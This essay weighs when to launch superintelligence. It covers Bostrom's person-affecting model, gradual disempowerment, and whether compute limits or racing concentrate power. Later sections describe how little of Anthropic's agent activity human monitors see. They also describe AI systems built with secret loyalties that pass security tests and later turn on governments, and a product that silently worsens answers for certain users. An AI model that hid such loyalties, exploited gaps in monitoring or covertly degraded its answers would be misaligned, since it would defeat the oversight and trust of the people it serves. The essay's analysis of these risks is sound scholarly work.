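One could object that the old have already had their share of life. On this view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond 70 adds little, which would favour the young and a much later launch. Bostrom replies that people may undervalue extra years in old age because they associate them with pain and loneliness, which successful AI might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would have given up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value their lives, but it doesn't show that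 they would risk their grandchildren's lives to live longer.

Bostrom considers family ties too, but thinks they roughly cancel out, since young people who have time to wait also love parents who don't. But even if the generations love each other equally, a failed launch would take perhaps 70 years from a grandchild, while a delay might take a few ordinary years from a grandparent. These losses are comparable only if the grandparent would otherwise have lived for centuries.

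Haggstrom doubts that these calculations describe what people want. He suspects that the average person would reject as absurd even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years. He was 58 when he wrote this, so he isn't speaking for the young. He considers it paternalism for advocates of an early launch to say that people are confused about their own interests, and he could not support such paternalism when it might kill everyone. His claim about the average person is a guess, but Bostrom has no survey of this question either.

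Bostrom also points out that if the people in charge are never very old or very ill, each new group of them may have personal reasons to put off the launch. In the model itself, the recommended wait gets shorter each year, because the risk keeps falling while the level of risk at which to launch stays the same. One critic was therefore mistaken to worry that repeating the calculation would always give the same delay.

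### People who don't exist yet

The analysis so far takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. An impersonal view also counts people who could exist later, and it leads to very different answers. Bostrom is better known for work based on the impersonal view. He notes that his earlier paper *Astronomical Waste* (2003) showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile in theory if they lower existential risk.

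If humanity could survive for a billion years and every year were equally valuable, a delay of ten million years would lose 1 percent of the total value. That delay would be worth accepting if it reduced the risk of extinction by about one percentage point. The 248 million deaths from a four-year delay would barely change this calculation. Haggstrom recalls a 2013 paper in which Bostrom valued cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point at no less than 100 million human lives.

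But people would face other threats during a long delay. If these carried a 0.1 percent risk of extinction each year, humanity would almost certainly not survive a wait of ten million years. The timing formula also works for the impersonal view if we replace ordinary deaths with this yearly risk of extinction and ignore the comparatively tiny loss from starting later. With a 50 percent risk from AI that falls by 10 percent a year, the best time to launch is after about 38 years, when the risk is slightly below 1 percent. If the risk falls by only 1 percent a year, the best wait is about 170 years. Bostrom left the impersonal analysis for future work, so these figures aren't his, and progress is unlikely to stay steady for 170 years. Still, the figures suggest that counting future people supports waiting for decades or centuries rather than millions of years, as long as safety research keeps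 making progress.

Haggstrom was angry that Bostrom published the person-affecting half of the analysis and postponed the other half, which he may never finish. He thinks this lets Bostrom argue for speed and then, if challenged, say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. The paper states its limits in its subtitle and near the beginning. But it ends with a slogan that is easy to quote without those limits, and Haggstrom dreads policymakers taking it literally.

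In discussion, Bostrom said he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible mixed view and that philosophers should work out what each part implies. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but it doesn't show governments are indifferent to extinction. His critics pointed out that many living people want humanity to continue, so a calculation of what is best for existing people would have to count that wish.

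Some accelerationists reject the impersonal view because it gives almost no weight to the billions of people alive today. This is a serious objection to deciding the question solely by the number of future lives. The Effective Altruism Forum post *why i reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* makes a different objection. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would probably end any chance of life from Earth spreading into space, but the post argues that this reasoning is much less convincing for AI, because AI systems that destroyed humanity might survive and could spread into space themselves. This objection works only if those systems' existence would be worth something, and it doesn't lessen the harm to the people they killed.

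Someone who holds a mixed view can choose a wait between nine years and 38. One critic considered what would happen if people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the original worked case, with the death rate Bostrom used, launching after 9.4 years gives a life expectancy of about 910 years. Giving up a tenth of that would allow a wait of nearly 20 years, which would reduce the risk of extinction at launch from 19 percent to about 6 percent.

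## Human participation as the price of progress

Bostrom's models account for how long people live and how good their lives are, but not separately for whether people still take part in work and decisions. Buterin gives participation more weight. According to the summary that Coinlive republished, the paths that computing power can't speed up are those that take human involvement seriously.

Human participation includes doing AI research, holding economic power because others need your work, and having a say in whether anyone builds more powerful systems. People could lose any one of these and keep the other two. For example, a country could automate all its AI laboratories and still hold a referendum on superintelligence, or keep everyone in work while a few executives decided what to build.

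Human participation in research slows progress because people become the bottleneck. If AI did nine-tenths of a project instantly but people took as long as before over the remaining tenth, the project would finish in a tenth of the time, and more chips wouldn't speed it up further. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic has already run into it, because its Claude models produce so much code that human review now holds up the work.

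In the wider economy, a company that waits for people to approve its decisions may lose to one that doesn't. Training an expert also takes years, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power. Giving the public a say also takes time, but people can debate and vote while research continues, so it slows progress mainly because they might refuse.

### How much AI research people still do

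In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the share Claude "leads" rose from less than 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Claude leads a task if it completes most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude leads or collaborates closely with people in more than 90 percent of the work, but it doesn't work entirely on its own in any area Anthropic measured.

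Anthropic rated its own work, using records such as Slack messages. The company acknowledged that laboratories have no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The index may also exaggerate how suddenly Claude's role grew, because a slight improvement at many tasks Claude could almost lead before would let it lead them all at about the same time. Still, the increase is probably too large to come from rating errors alone.

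At OpenAI, people direct a growing amount of work done by agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work OpenAI delegates, not how many researchers agents could replace. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning, and people still decided which results to pursue and whether to release a system. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes such a researcher as a system that could set its own research questions with less human input.

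Human supervision of AI agents is already limited in places. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff receive about 50 of the most urgent. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts in every thousand are flagged. If both figures describe the same system, staff receive about one in every one to two million transcripts. Engineers presumably also check their own agents' work, but nobody could read most of what the agents write.

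Keeping people in charge of AI doesn't ensure that most people stay involved. The Decoder reported that Anthropic has sketched a future in which people still set the direction, but a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

Researchers' participation matters to everyone else because a company that needs its staff has to keep them, which gives them leverage over it. OpenAI's employees got Sam Altman reinstated in 2023 by threatening to leave after the board fired him, so staff don't always use that leverage in favour of caution. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that an Anthropic employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Such departures will matter less to a company whose AI agents can do the work.

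### Whether welfare can make up for the loss

The argument for giving up participation treats it as a means to a good life:

1. Participation matters because of the welfare it brings, such as income and a sense of purpose.
2. Advanced AI could add more welfare than people lose by no longer taking part.
3. So people would be better off overall.
4. So nobody should slow AI down just to preserve participation.

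This argument is persuasive about AI research, which hardly anyone does now. A patient who receives a new drug has little reason to care whether a person or a machine discovered it. People have also given up other kinds of participation without much regret. Few people in rich countries grow their own food, and most would not want to.

A more ambitious version of the argument draws on history. Farming destroyed the hunter-gatherers' way of life, and industry later destroyed much of the farmers', yet few people now wish that either change had never happened. On this view, people today should accept losing their own way of life in return for prosperity, as earlier generations did.

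But the people who are glad about farming are those who gained from it. Farmers killed or drove out many hunter-gatherers, who never agreed to a trade and got nothing in return. The change may still have been good overall, but it isn't an example of compensation. Hunter-gatherers who counted only the interests of people then alive might reasonably have rejected farming, so the historical argument is hard to reconcile with Bostrom's person-affecting calculations.

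The earlier changes also gave people new sources of leverage. Landowners needed labourers, and factories needed workers, who could strike. If AI could do nearly all work better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see what their next source of leverage would be.

Bostrom's choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it shows how much the compensation argument depends on very long lives. Suppose that losing all participation made each year after a successful launch worth only a tenth as much. The highest acceptable risk of extinction would then fall from 97 percent to

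1 − 10 × 40/1,400 = 71 percent

Someone who thought powerlessness would take away nine-tenths of life's value would therefore still accept a 71 percent chance of killing everyone, because 1,400 years at a tenth of the value are worth more than 40 years at full value. The table applies the same formula to his other assumptions.

| Life after a successful launch | Each year keeps its full value | Each year is worth half as much | Each year is worth a tenth as much |
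|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97% | 94% | 71% |
| 1,400 years, with future years discounted at 3 percent | 44% | Never launch | Never launch |
| 60 years | 33% | Never launch | Never launch |

"Never launch" means that launching would make people worse off even with no risk of extinction. With 3 percent discounting, that happens once powerlessness removes about 44 percent of a year's value. With a life expectancy of 60 years, it happens once powerlessness removes a third. In this model, enough welfare can compensate for lost participation, but only under generous assumptions about how long people would live and how much they care about the distant future.

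The argument that participation makes life better won't persuade someone who accepts those assumptions. A defender of participation has to argue instead that people have a right to it, that the gamble requires their consent, or that losing participation would endanger the promised welfare.

### Whether people have a right to take part

A right can rule out this kind of trade even if the trade would make someone better off. For example, a government that took away a man's vote and paid him a large sum would still wrong him, even if he enjoyed the money.

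It is less clear what people have a right to take part in. The weavers who lost their livelihoods to power looms deserved help, but few people think they should have had a veto over looms. Nor does a member of the public have a right to join OpenAI's research staff. People have the strongest claim to a say in the decision to build superintelligence, because those who build it would impose a risk of death on everyone else. A town can reasonably demand a say over a chemical plant next door even if the plant would make the town richer.

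An accelerationist could answer that 170,000 deaths a day is an emergency, and that rights give way in emergencies. Governments do restrict people's freedom during epidemics. But people put up with such restrictions partly because they end, and partly because voters can later remove a government that abused its emergency powers. Neither safeguard would exist if people gave up their say for good.

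The appeal to rights is a fairly strong argument for giving the public a say over superintelligence, but a weak one for preserving particular jobs. Even a right to a say doesn't settle how fast AI should be developed, since people could vote to develop it quickly.

### Consent and public opinion

Haggstrom's demand for majority consent makes participation valuable for a different reason, which is that it lets people agree to a gamble, or even to giving up participation itself. Someone who knowingly accepts a risk has much less to complain about if it goes badly. Hardly anyone is in that position at present. Haggstrom remarks that his own chance of being killed by an AI catastrophe before he reaches 65 depends more on Amodei than on almost anybody else, though he never gave Amodei that role.

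The argument from consent also counts against waiting, because nobody consented to that either. A woman with a terminal illness might want superintelligence launched tomorrow, and a majority that voted for a ten-year delay would overrule her about her own life. Requiring unanimous consent would rule out both launching and waiting. A majority vote avoids that problem, but it makes consent a matter of fair procedure, and the minority still bears a risk it didn't accept.

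Permanence is another problem. People normally accept losing a vote because they can try again. A vote to hand all future decisions to AI would remove that chance, both for the losing side and for children and people not yet born. Consent is therefore a better justification for a limited, reversible step than for a single final launch.

The companies say they want the public involved. OpenAI writes that AGI must be "democratically governed", and Anthropic wrote when it published its index that "the public needs more information", as Ghaffary reported. The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. More information would help people judge a decision to develop superintelligence, but the Statement's condition would also let them block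 it by withholding their support.

Some evidence suggests that the public would be reluctant. In *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, Clarke says polling clearly shows that people are more concerned about AI than excited by it. He gives no figures, but he has no obvious motive to exaggerate, since he would side with the accelerationists if he had to choose. He suggests that frightening stories may spread faster than happy ones. He also thinks that people who promote AI with little thought for the harm it will do seem to approve of that harm.

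People who worry about AI may still accept its risks, just as a patient can dread an operation and still want it. To learn whether people consent, a pollster would have to describe the choice, for instance between a 5 percent risk of extinction now and a 2 percent risk in ten years, and say what people might lose by waiting. Few people have thought about that choice, so their answers could depend heavily on the wording. A pollster could also ask separately how fast AI should advance and whether there should be a vote before anyone launches a superintelligence, since someone might want both rapid progress and a vote.

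Bostrom gives several reasons why the launch date people say they want may differ from the one best for them. They may have mistaken beliefs about the risk, give the answer they think others approve of, or care about a grandchild more than about themselves. The first two could justify trusting a poll less, but the third could not, because a grandmother who would rather wait for her grandchild's sake has made no error. A planner who launched early on her behalf would be ignoring what she values.

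Elected leaders can also reach a different answer from the one polls suggest. Ghaffary reports that when Amodei called for regulation in September 2026, President Trump dismissed fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new rules. An accelerationist could fairly call this a democratic decision, but voters choose a president for many reasons, and most of the people a catastrophe would kill can't vote in American elections.

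### What might happen once nobody needs people

The third reply accepts that welfare is what matters and denies that people would keep it for long after losing their influence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a detailed case for this. It doesn't require a sudden jump in capability or an AI system that rebels, and every system could be doing what its owner asked:

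1. Economies and states serve people fairly well because people vote and choose what to buy, and because nothing works without human labour and thought.
2. Once AI can do the same work better or more cheaply, competition will push companies and states to use it instead.
3. As they come to need people less, they will have less reason to serve them.
4. People will find it hard to resist, because those who profit from AI can use their money to influence laws and public opinion.
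5. So people could permanently lose their influence and eventually even the means to stay alive.

Wages have made up about 60 percent of American output for more than a century, and consumer spending now accounts for about 70 percent. Companies mostly make what people want because people have money, and most people have money because they work. If AI did the work, that money would go elsewhere unless governments redistributed it. Companies would then have more reason to build data centres and less to build homes. Land and energy could become too expensive for people even as total output grew.

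Wages might also give a misleading signal. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise during the first part of automation and collapse before AI has taken over every task. Someone watching wages in the early years could conclude that AI was making workers more valuable. People might also stop learning skills they expected AI to take over, which would make it harder to go back.

States depend on people in similar ways. They need taxpayers, so they have a reason to educate their citizens and keep them reasonably content. Even a dictator needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that runs on AI to one that is funded by oil and has less need to listen to its citizens. Elections could continue, but officials might rely on AI to write and interpret laws so complicated that voters couldn't tell what to object to.

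The usual remedy is to tax AI profits and pay everyone an income. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which AI displaces workers and people can't afford to live, and concludes that managing the risk would involve, in large part, integrating AI carefully and meeting people's economic needs. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution shifts the problem to the state. Citizens who live on government payments no longer fund the government, so it has less reason to listen to them. It also gains power over them, because it could cut the payments.

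This argument is harder for accelerationists to dismiss than the other two because it affects how long people live, which they care about most. Suppose that after a successful launch, powerlessness exposed each person to an extra 1 percent chance of death every year. Life expectancy would be about 93 years instead of 1,400, and Bostrom's cutoff would fall from 97 to 57 percent. Reducing the value of every year by nine-tenths would lower the cutoff less. If the extra risk were 2.4 percent a year, launching would add no years of life.

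### Whether disempowerment is likely

Nobody has measured that extra risk, and there are good reasons to doubt that it would be large. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes matters worse and describe a society that slides towards disaster without serious opposition. People who feel threatened organise, and their governments sometimes change course. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before such AI exists.

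Events in September 2026 give Jedlička some support. Coxon's resignation and the calls for a slower pace came while people still did or supervised all of Anthropic's research. But his argument implies that the future is less predictable, not that it is safe. Resistance could fail, and a violent conflict over AI could do enormous harm.

Retired people are a more reassuring example. Most of them do no paid work, yet rich democracies support them well and politicians compete for their votes. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these states still depend on the pensioners' children, who love their parents and expect to grow old themselves. Norway is a stronger example. It remained a democracy after oil made it rich, although it was already a democracy when it found the oil and it kept taxing its citizens. This suggests that a state can keep serving people it needs less, at least if it has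 strong institutions before the money arrives.

The argument is weakest where it moves from most people losing influence to everyone losing it. Somebody will own the AI systems. If the systems are obedient, an owner who feared losing control could ask them whether that was happening and tell them to stop. Kulveit and colleagues answer that an owner who insisted on understanding every decision would lose to competitors who didn't. This may be true of companies in a close race, but it is less convincing if a few owners could agree on limits or if one was far ahead. The owners might then keep their power while everyone else lost theirs, which is closer to a deliberate seizure of power.

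Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent gradual disempowerment. Slowing AI down wouldn't remove the incentives they describe, but it could give people more time to use the leverage they still have, since strikes put pressure on employers only while employers need workers. A guaranteed income or a public stake in AI companies would therefore be easier to win before automation than after, and harder to take away if the law already protected it.

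People would need to see their influence shrinking to know how much time is left. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. Anthropic's index is an early measure of this kind, but it covers only one company, which does the measuring itself.

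## Whether speed or limits concentrate power

The owners of advanced AI might keep their influence while everyone else loses theirs, and some might aim for that. Accelerationists and safety-first writers both fear this outcome. Accelerationists expect limits to cause it because somebody has to enforce them, while safety-first writers expect it to come from a race that somebody could win.

Concentrated power isn't a catastrophe by itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who predicts a catastrophe has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why nobody manages to correct it. This requirement applies to both accelerationist and safety-first arguments.

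### How limits could concentrate power

The case against limits runs as follows:

1. A compute limit needs licences, inspections and a body that can punish violators.
2. Large companies can bear these costs more easily than small ones, and have more influence over the rules.
3. So fewer companies build advanced AI.
4. The enforcer decides who may use a technology that matters to nearly everything.
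5. So the enforcer and a few companies gain power that others may be unable to take back.

Howard (2023) made the open-source version of this argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a response to a white paper on safety standards and licences for the most advanced models. Many of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI or Google. Because nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, Howard expected regulators to deny the public direct access to the models and allow only a restricted service such as ChatGPT. Company staff would still have the full version and could use it to build the next one. He thought a licensing board might become "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

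Howard also argued that restrictions wouldn't stop the people they should. A thief can copy a trained model, so criminals and hostile states might get the full version while honest outsiders couldn't. This is a serious objection to relying on secrecy, but if stealing a model takes a skilled team, many attackers who could have used a free download still can't get it.

In Cognitive Revolution's *a16z on Protecting Little Tech*, Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the investment firm a16z, made the commercial version of the argument. He objects to safety rules that would cover only five, ten or fifteen companies, arguing that lawmakers who write them accept a concentrated market and help create it. His firm invests in start-ups, so it has a financial interest in the question.

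The cost of compliance can favour large companies. A cost of $5 million a year would be 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but half for a start-up with revenue of $10 million. But a rule that exempts small companies puts the cost on large ones, which should help start-ups if it has any effect. Perault wants a founder with ten engineers to be able to build the most advanced models, which the rule would cover. Howard put the cost of training such a model at about $100 million in 2023, and anyone who could raise that could probably raise another $5 million.

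Perault has a better example in SB 813, a California bill that would have protected companies from some lawsuits if they joined a voluntary regulatory scheme. If joining were expensive, only the largest companies could afford the protection. Economists call this regulatory capture, in which companies turn rules that should restrain them to their own advantage.

A hard cap on training could also protect whoever was ahead when it began. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP but leave existing systems in use. The owner of a model trained above the cap could keep selling it, while newcomers could not legally train an equivalent. Newcomers could build on DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download and whose developers used four or five times as much compute as the cap allows, but they would still trail the strongest closed models.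 Governments could make the owners sell access on equal terms, but that would give the enforcer another power.

The power of whoever enforces the limits is a harder problem than the power of the companies. Scher and colleagues would begin with an Executive Council of the United States and China, kept small so that it could change the rules quickly. Each country would independently check on the other. This protects fairly well against one of them cheating, but it doesn't help a third country or a citizen who wants to resist both.

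Buterin suggested in his 80,000 Hours interview that many people might accept their own government taking control of AI, but would probably feel differently about a major government picked at random.

### Whether a long pause leads to a police state

Some opponents of an indefinite pause argue that it would eventually require a world government with totalitarian powers. Their argument depends on algorithmic progress, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that such progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. Today, a single chip sustaining 10^15 operations per second would take about 32 years to train a system that requires 10^24 operations. After ten years of progress at that rate, the same chip could train an equally capable system in under five hours. To prevent that, the enforcer would have to monitor individual computers everywhere.

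Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and consider it wrong to try, which is partly why they would restrict research as well as chips. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Monitoring that many researchers is far less oppressive than monitoring everyone, but officials would still decide what scientists may study.

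Supporters of a pause answer that governments would abandon it before they accepted a world police state. That is plausible for a democracy whose voters could see the harm, but a government that already watches its citizens closely might welcome the excuse to tighten control. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once the danger had passed, but leaders who had gained power from the restrictions would judge whether it had.

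Their main reply to the charge of authoritarianism is that the present course is much worse, though they admit that officials could abuse centralised chips and the tracking of researchers. They think a private company will probably build the first superintelligence with little public oversight. If it obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world, and others would have few ways to remove them. A halt would give people time to build institutions first. They would also give the enforcer narrow legal powers, require it to be open about its work and divide control among several countries.

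The comparison is strong if superintelligence is close and its makers can control it. If it is decades away, the enforcer would hold real powers to prevent a tyranny that is only hypothetical. Scher and colleagues also point out that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and inspects nuclear facilities. The nuclear example is more reassuring, since many people already regard the surveillance as an abuse. When Scher and colleagues announced the proposal in November 2025, they promised a later post on authoritarianism, but none of the posts listed on the MIRI Technical Governance Team's blog up to September 2026 had a title on that subject.

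### How a small lead could become a large one

Many opponents of limits hope that competition will keep power spread out. In one version, which Buterin calls "polytheistic AI", every country, and perhaps every company and person, has a capable AI and none can dominate. He thinks this arrangement makes sense by the standards of ordinary politics but may be unstable, depending on how AI grows.

Suppose one developer has a capability of 1.1 and another has 1.0. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, each multiplies its capability by the same factor in any period, so the ratio between them stays at 1.1 forever. Growth can also speed up as capability rises, for example because better systems do better AI research. A simple formula for this is

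dx/dt = x²

where x is capability and t is time. A developer that doubles its capability then grows four times as fast. Starting from x₀, capability at time t is

x(t) = x₀ / (1 − x₀t)

| Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 9.2 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 0.9 | 110 | 10 | 11 |

Both developers' progress follows the same formula, and the follower reaches each level about 0.09 units of time after the leader. If a unit were five years, that delay would be about five and a half months. The delay never changes, but a few months' progress amounts to far more at the end than at the start. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same point about countries and companies that follow identical paths. Buterin's worst case is a sudden jump, in which one developer makes a discovery and uses it to make all the other discoveries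 before anyone catches up.

In the formula, the leader's capability becomes infinite shortly after time 0.9, which can't happen. Growth has to slow at some point, and then the follower begins to close the gap. A temporary lead becomes permanent only if the leader uses it to stop others from catching up, for instance by seizing resources or disabling their computers.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines whether a country could do this through economic growth, without attacking anyone. If growth kept speeding up for long enough, the leading country could produce more than 99 percent of the world's output. But Forethought concludes that the leader would outgrow the world only if it tried hard to do so. A country that kept its technology to itself would lose some of the trade that helps it grow.

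Countries that are behind can catch up by copying the leader as well as by growing. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects copying to get much harder once AI does the research, because no human employee would know the important secrets and no human spy could get hired to learn them. The commenter thinks even a small country could then outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or possibly months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Those last two conditions matter a lot, because rivals that saw themselves falling behind would have strong reasons to attack the country or cut off its trade.

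Companies also have a reason to widen the gap themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic was criticized for a policy that, according to Konwinski's *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), could silently worsen its product's answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Howard suggested the opposite rule for anyone who wants to slow AI's self-improvement. The company with the best model would not use it for frontier research, but everyone else could. The second-best company could then use the model to overtake the first, so the frontier could still advance, contrary to Howard's claim that the rule would stop it "by definition". But the rule would make a long lead much harder to keep. Howard doesn't want to slow self-improvement and would rather open it to everybody.

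### What happens when nobody has to obey

A lead in AI gives someone resources, but a ruler also needs people to carry out orders. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) quotes a 2023 essay in which Buterin noted that OpenAI served more than 100 million customers with 500 employees. Buterin feared that similar tools would let an elite of 500 people, or a board of five, control a country.

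At present a government can't badly mistreat the families and neighbours of its own soldiers and police, because the soldiers and police might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to weaken this restraint. They add that a state with capable AI might predict unrest and stop it before protesters could pressure the government. Buterin, who comes from Russia, says the police there already let a protest happen, identify the participants with cameras and facial recognition, and visit them days or months later.

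*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could enable a seizure of power even in an established democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the head of state. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into AI systems, so that military robots passed their security tests and later turned on the government. Or a few people with exclusive access to the best systems could use them for strategy, persuasion and hacking until they were strong enough to take over.

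Replacing people with AI could make a coup much easier, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a coup needs 50 officers, and each has a 5 percent chance of refusing or warning somebody. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 go along is about 8 percent. If AI does the work of 45 of them, the chance that the remaining five go along is about 77 percent. Real officers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but the plotter would still have fewer people to win over.

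If developers trained an AI system to refuse illegal orders, every copy would refuse them, which might be safer than relying on frightened conscripts. But anyone able to retrain the system could remove the refusal from every copy at once. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want developers to set rules against AI helping with coups, outsiders to check AI systems for secret loyalties, and governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

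The danger may begin inside a company, before it releases anything. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that companies could develop intelligence analysis and cyberweapons for internal use that rival those of states, without the democratic checks that states face. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* adds that a private company's AGI would by default answer to the company's chief executive or corporate structure, and a chief executive with such help could outwit or ignore the board. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive in 2023 but couldn't keep him out, even though he had no such help. Forethought tentatively prefers a project led by government, but Buterin sees nationalisation as another path to totalitarianism, and a government project would give a head of state more direct access to the systems that a coup would need.

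Howard and Perault would rather punish harmful uses of AI than regulate its development. This approach works reasonably well for fraud or discrimination. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Perault, replied that a penalty can come too late, as it would for a laboratory that had caused a pandemic. A coup is an even clearer case, because people who succeed in one control the courts.

None of this requires fast progress. A country that automated its army over 50 years could end up just as exposed as one that did it in five. Speed adds to the danger mainly by making a lead more valuable and giving lawmakers less time to respond. A badly designed limit could also help a plotter, who would have fewer sites to seize if the country had moved all its chips into a few official ones. An accelerationist could consistently want both rapid progress and strict rules on military AI, and those rules would address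 part of the danger directly.

### Buterin's third answer

In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in 2024, Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome from AI, such as extinction, at about 8 or 9 percent. He also finds the prospect of an inescapable world government deeply frightening. Through his d/acc programme, he tries to reduce both dangers by changing which technologies people build.

Buterin's 2023 essay starts from the balance between attack and defence. It argues that people need a powerful protector, who can also oppress them, when attacking is easy, while small communities can look after themselves and trade freely when defending is easy. His example is Switzerland, which has mountains to protect it, a decentralised government and a long history of avoiding conquest. He wants technology to make defence easier for everyone through stronger infrastructure, protection against disease,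 secure software and better ways to check information.

For superintelligence itself, he hopes people will gradually merge with AI through brain-computer interfaces, so that humans remain part of the thinking. He wants a security-minded open-source movement to lead this work. Users of a closed device would have to trust its maker with their thoughts, whereas independent experts could inspect an open one.

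The 2025 essay gives d/acc a way to slow AI down in an emergency. Buterin would start by making people liable for the harm AI does, and would add his "pause button" only if that weren't enough. Large AI chips would then need weekly permission from several international bodies to keep running. The permission would cover all of the chips or none, so no official could switch off a rival's chips and leave an ally's running. This removes one of the most tempting abuses of a limit, although the international bodies could still threaten to shut down everyone's chips.

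Buterin supported his distrust of central control with polls of his Twitter followers. He asked whether they would rather see one body monopolise AI with a ten-year head start or see AI delayed by ten years for everyone. He asked this about nine bodies, including companies, governments and international organisations, and a majority chose the delay every time, by at least two to one in seven cases. Nielsen points out that people who follow a cryptocurrency founder tend to dislike central authority, so the polls are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. They are still some evidence that many people who like technology would accept a delay if the alternative were a monopoly.

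Nielsen admires d/acc but asks who would pay for it. Safety is a public good, meaning people benefit whether or not they pay, so companies supply too little of it. The makers of Covid-19 vaccines kept almost none of the value they created, and Nielsen thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times as much. Buterin doesn't explain how to make the market reward such work.

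Defensive technologies are also hard to distinguish from offensive ones. Countries often describe their nuclear weapons as defensive, and a state could kill people by withholding a vaccine, even though vaccines are about as defensive as a technology can be. An agency that decided which projects counted as defensive would hold some of the centralized power that d/acc is supposed to avoid.

Nielsen worries most about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could threaten civilisation and that almost anyone could make if they knew how. No defence would be reliable against them, and he thinks the only sensible policy may be for nobody to learn the recipe. Similarly, Scher and colleagues object that biological weapons may always be cheaper to use than to defend against. They add that even where defenders would eventually win, as they might in cybersecurity, attackers could have better tools for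 a while.

The same objection applies to open release, which Howard offers as a check on both companies and governments. He argues that most people are not malicious and that many experts with full access would find threats sooner than a few employees would. But if 100 million people used an open model and one in a million wanted to cause mass deaths, there would be 100 such people, and nobody could recall the copies. Whether the other users could stop them depends on the kind of attack. Programmers can patch a software flaw on millions of computers in a day, but doctors can't vaccinate millions of people against a new disease that quickly.

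Open release is therefore a much better idea for models that are weak at biology. It may also spread less power than its supporters hope. Nielsen notes that he could in principle rewrite his open-source browser, but like nearly everyone else he uses it as it comes. Future AI might do the rewriting for him, though he expects people would still find it hard to specify what they want. People who use an open model also depend on whoever owns the chips that can run it.

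### What evidence would show which danger is greater

An obvious measure is how far the leading developer is ahead of its followers. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement between those two countries without enforcement elsewhere might give them a couple of years before the next developer caught up. Another analysis by their team suggests that the compute needed to match an existing system may fall as much as 60-fold a year, far faster than the threefold estimate. At that rate, matching a leader would soon take very little compute, which would make a lasting lead less likely and a limit harder to enforce.

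The leader can also change. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the model other developers wanted to match in 2023, and in June 2026 Howard described Anthropic as the top laboratory. This change is some evidence that early advantages don't yet compound very strongly.

But a steady gap of six months could still leave the follower much weaker. In the worked example, the follower was never more than 0.09 units of time behind, but it ended up eleven times weaker. Researchers need to measure what the leader can do that the follower can't, as well as how many months separate them. They should do the same for open models, which would be a weak check even after a short delay if the newest closed systems could do something decisive during it.

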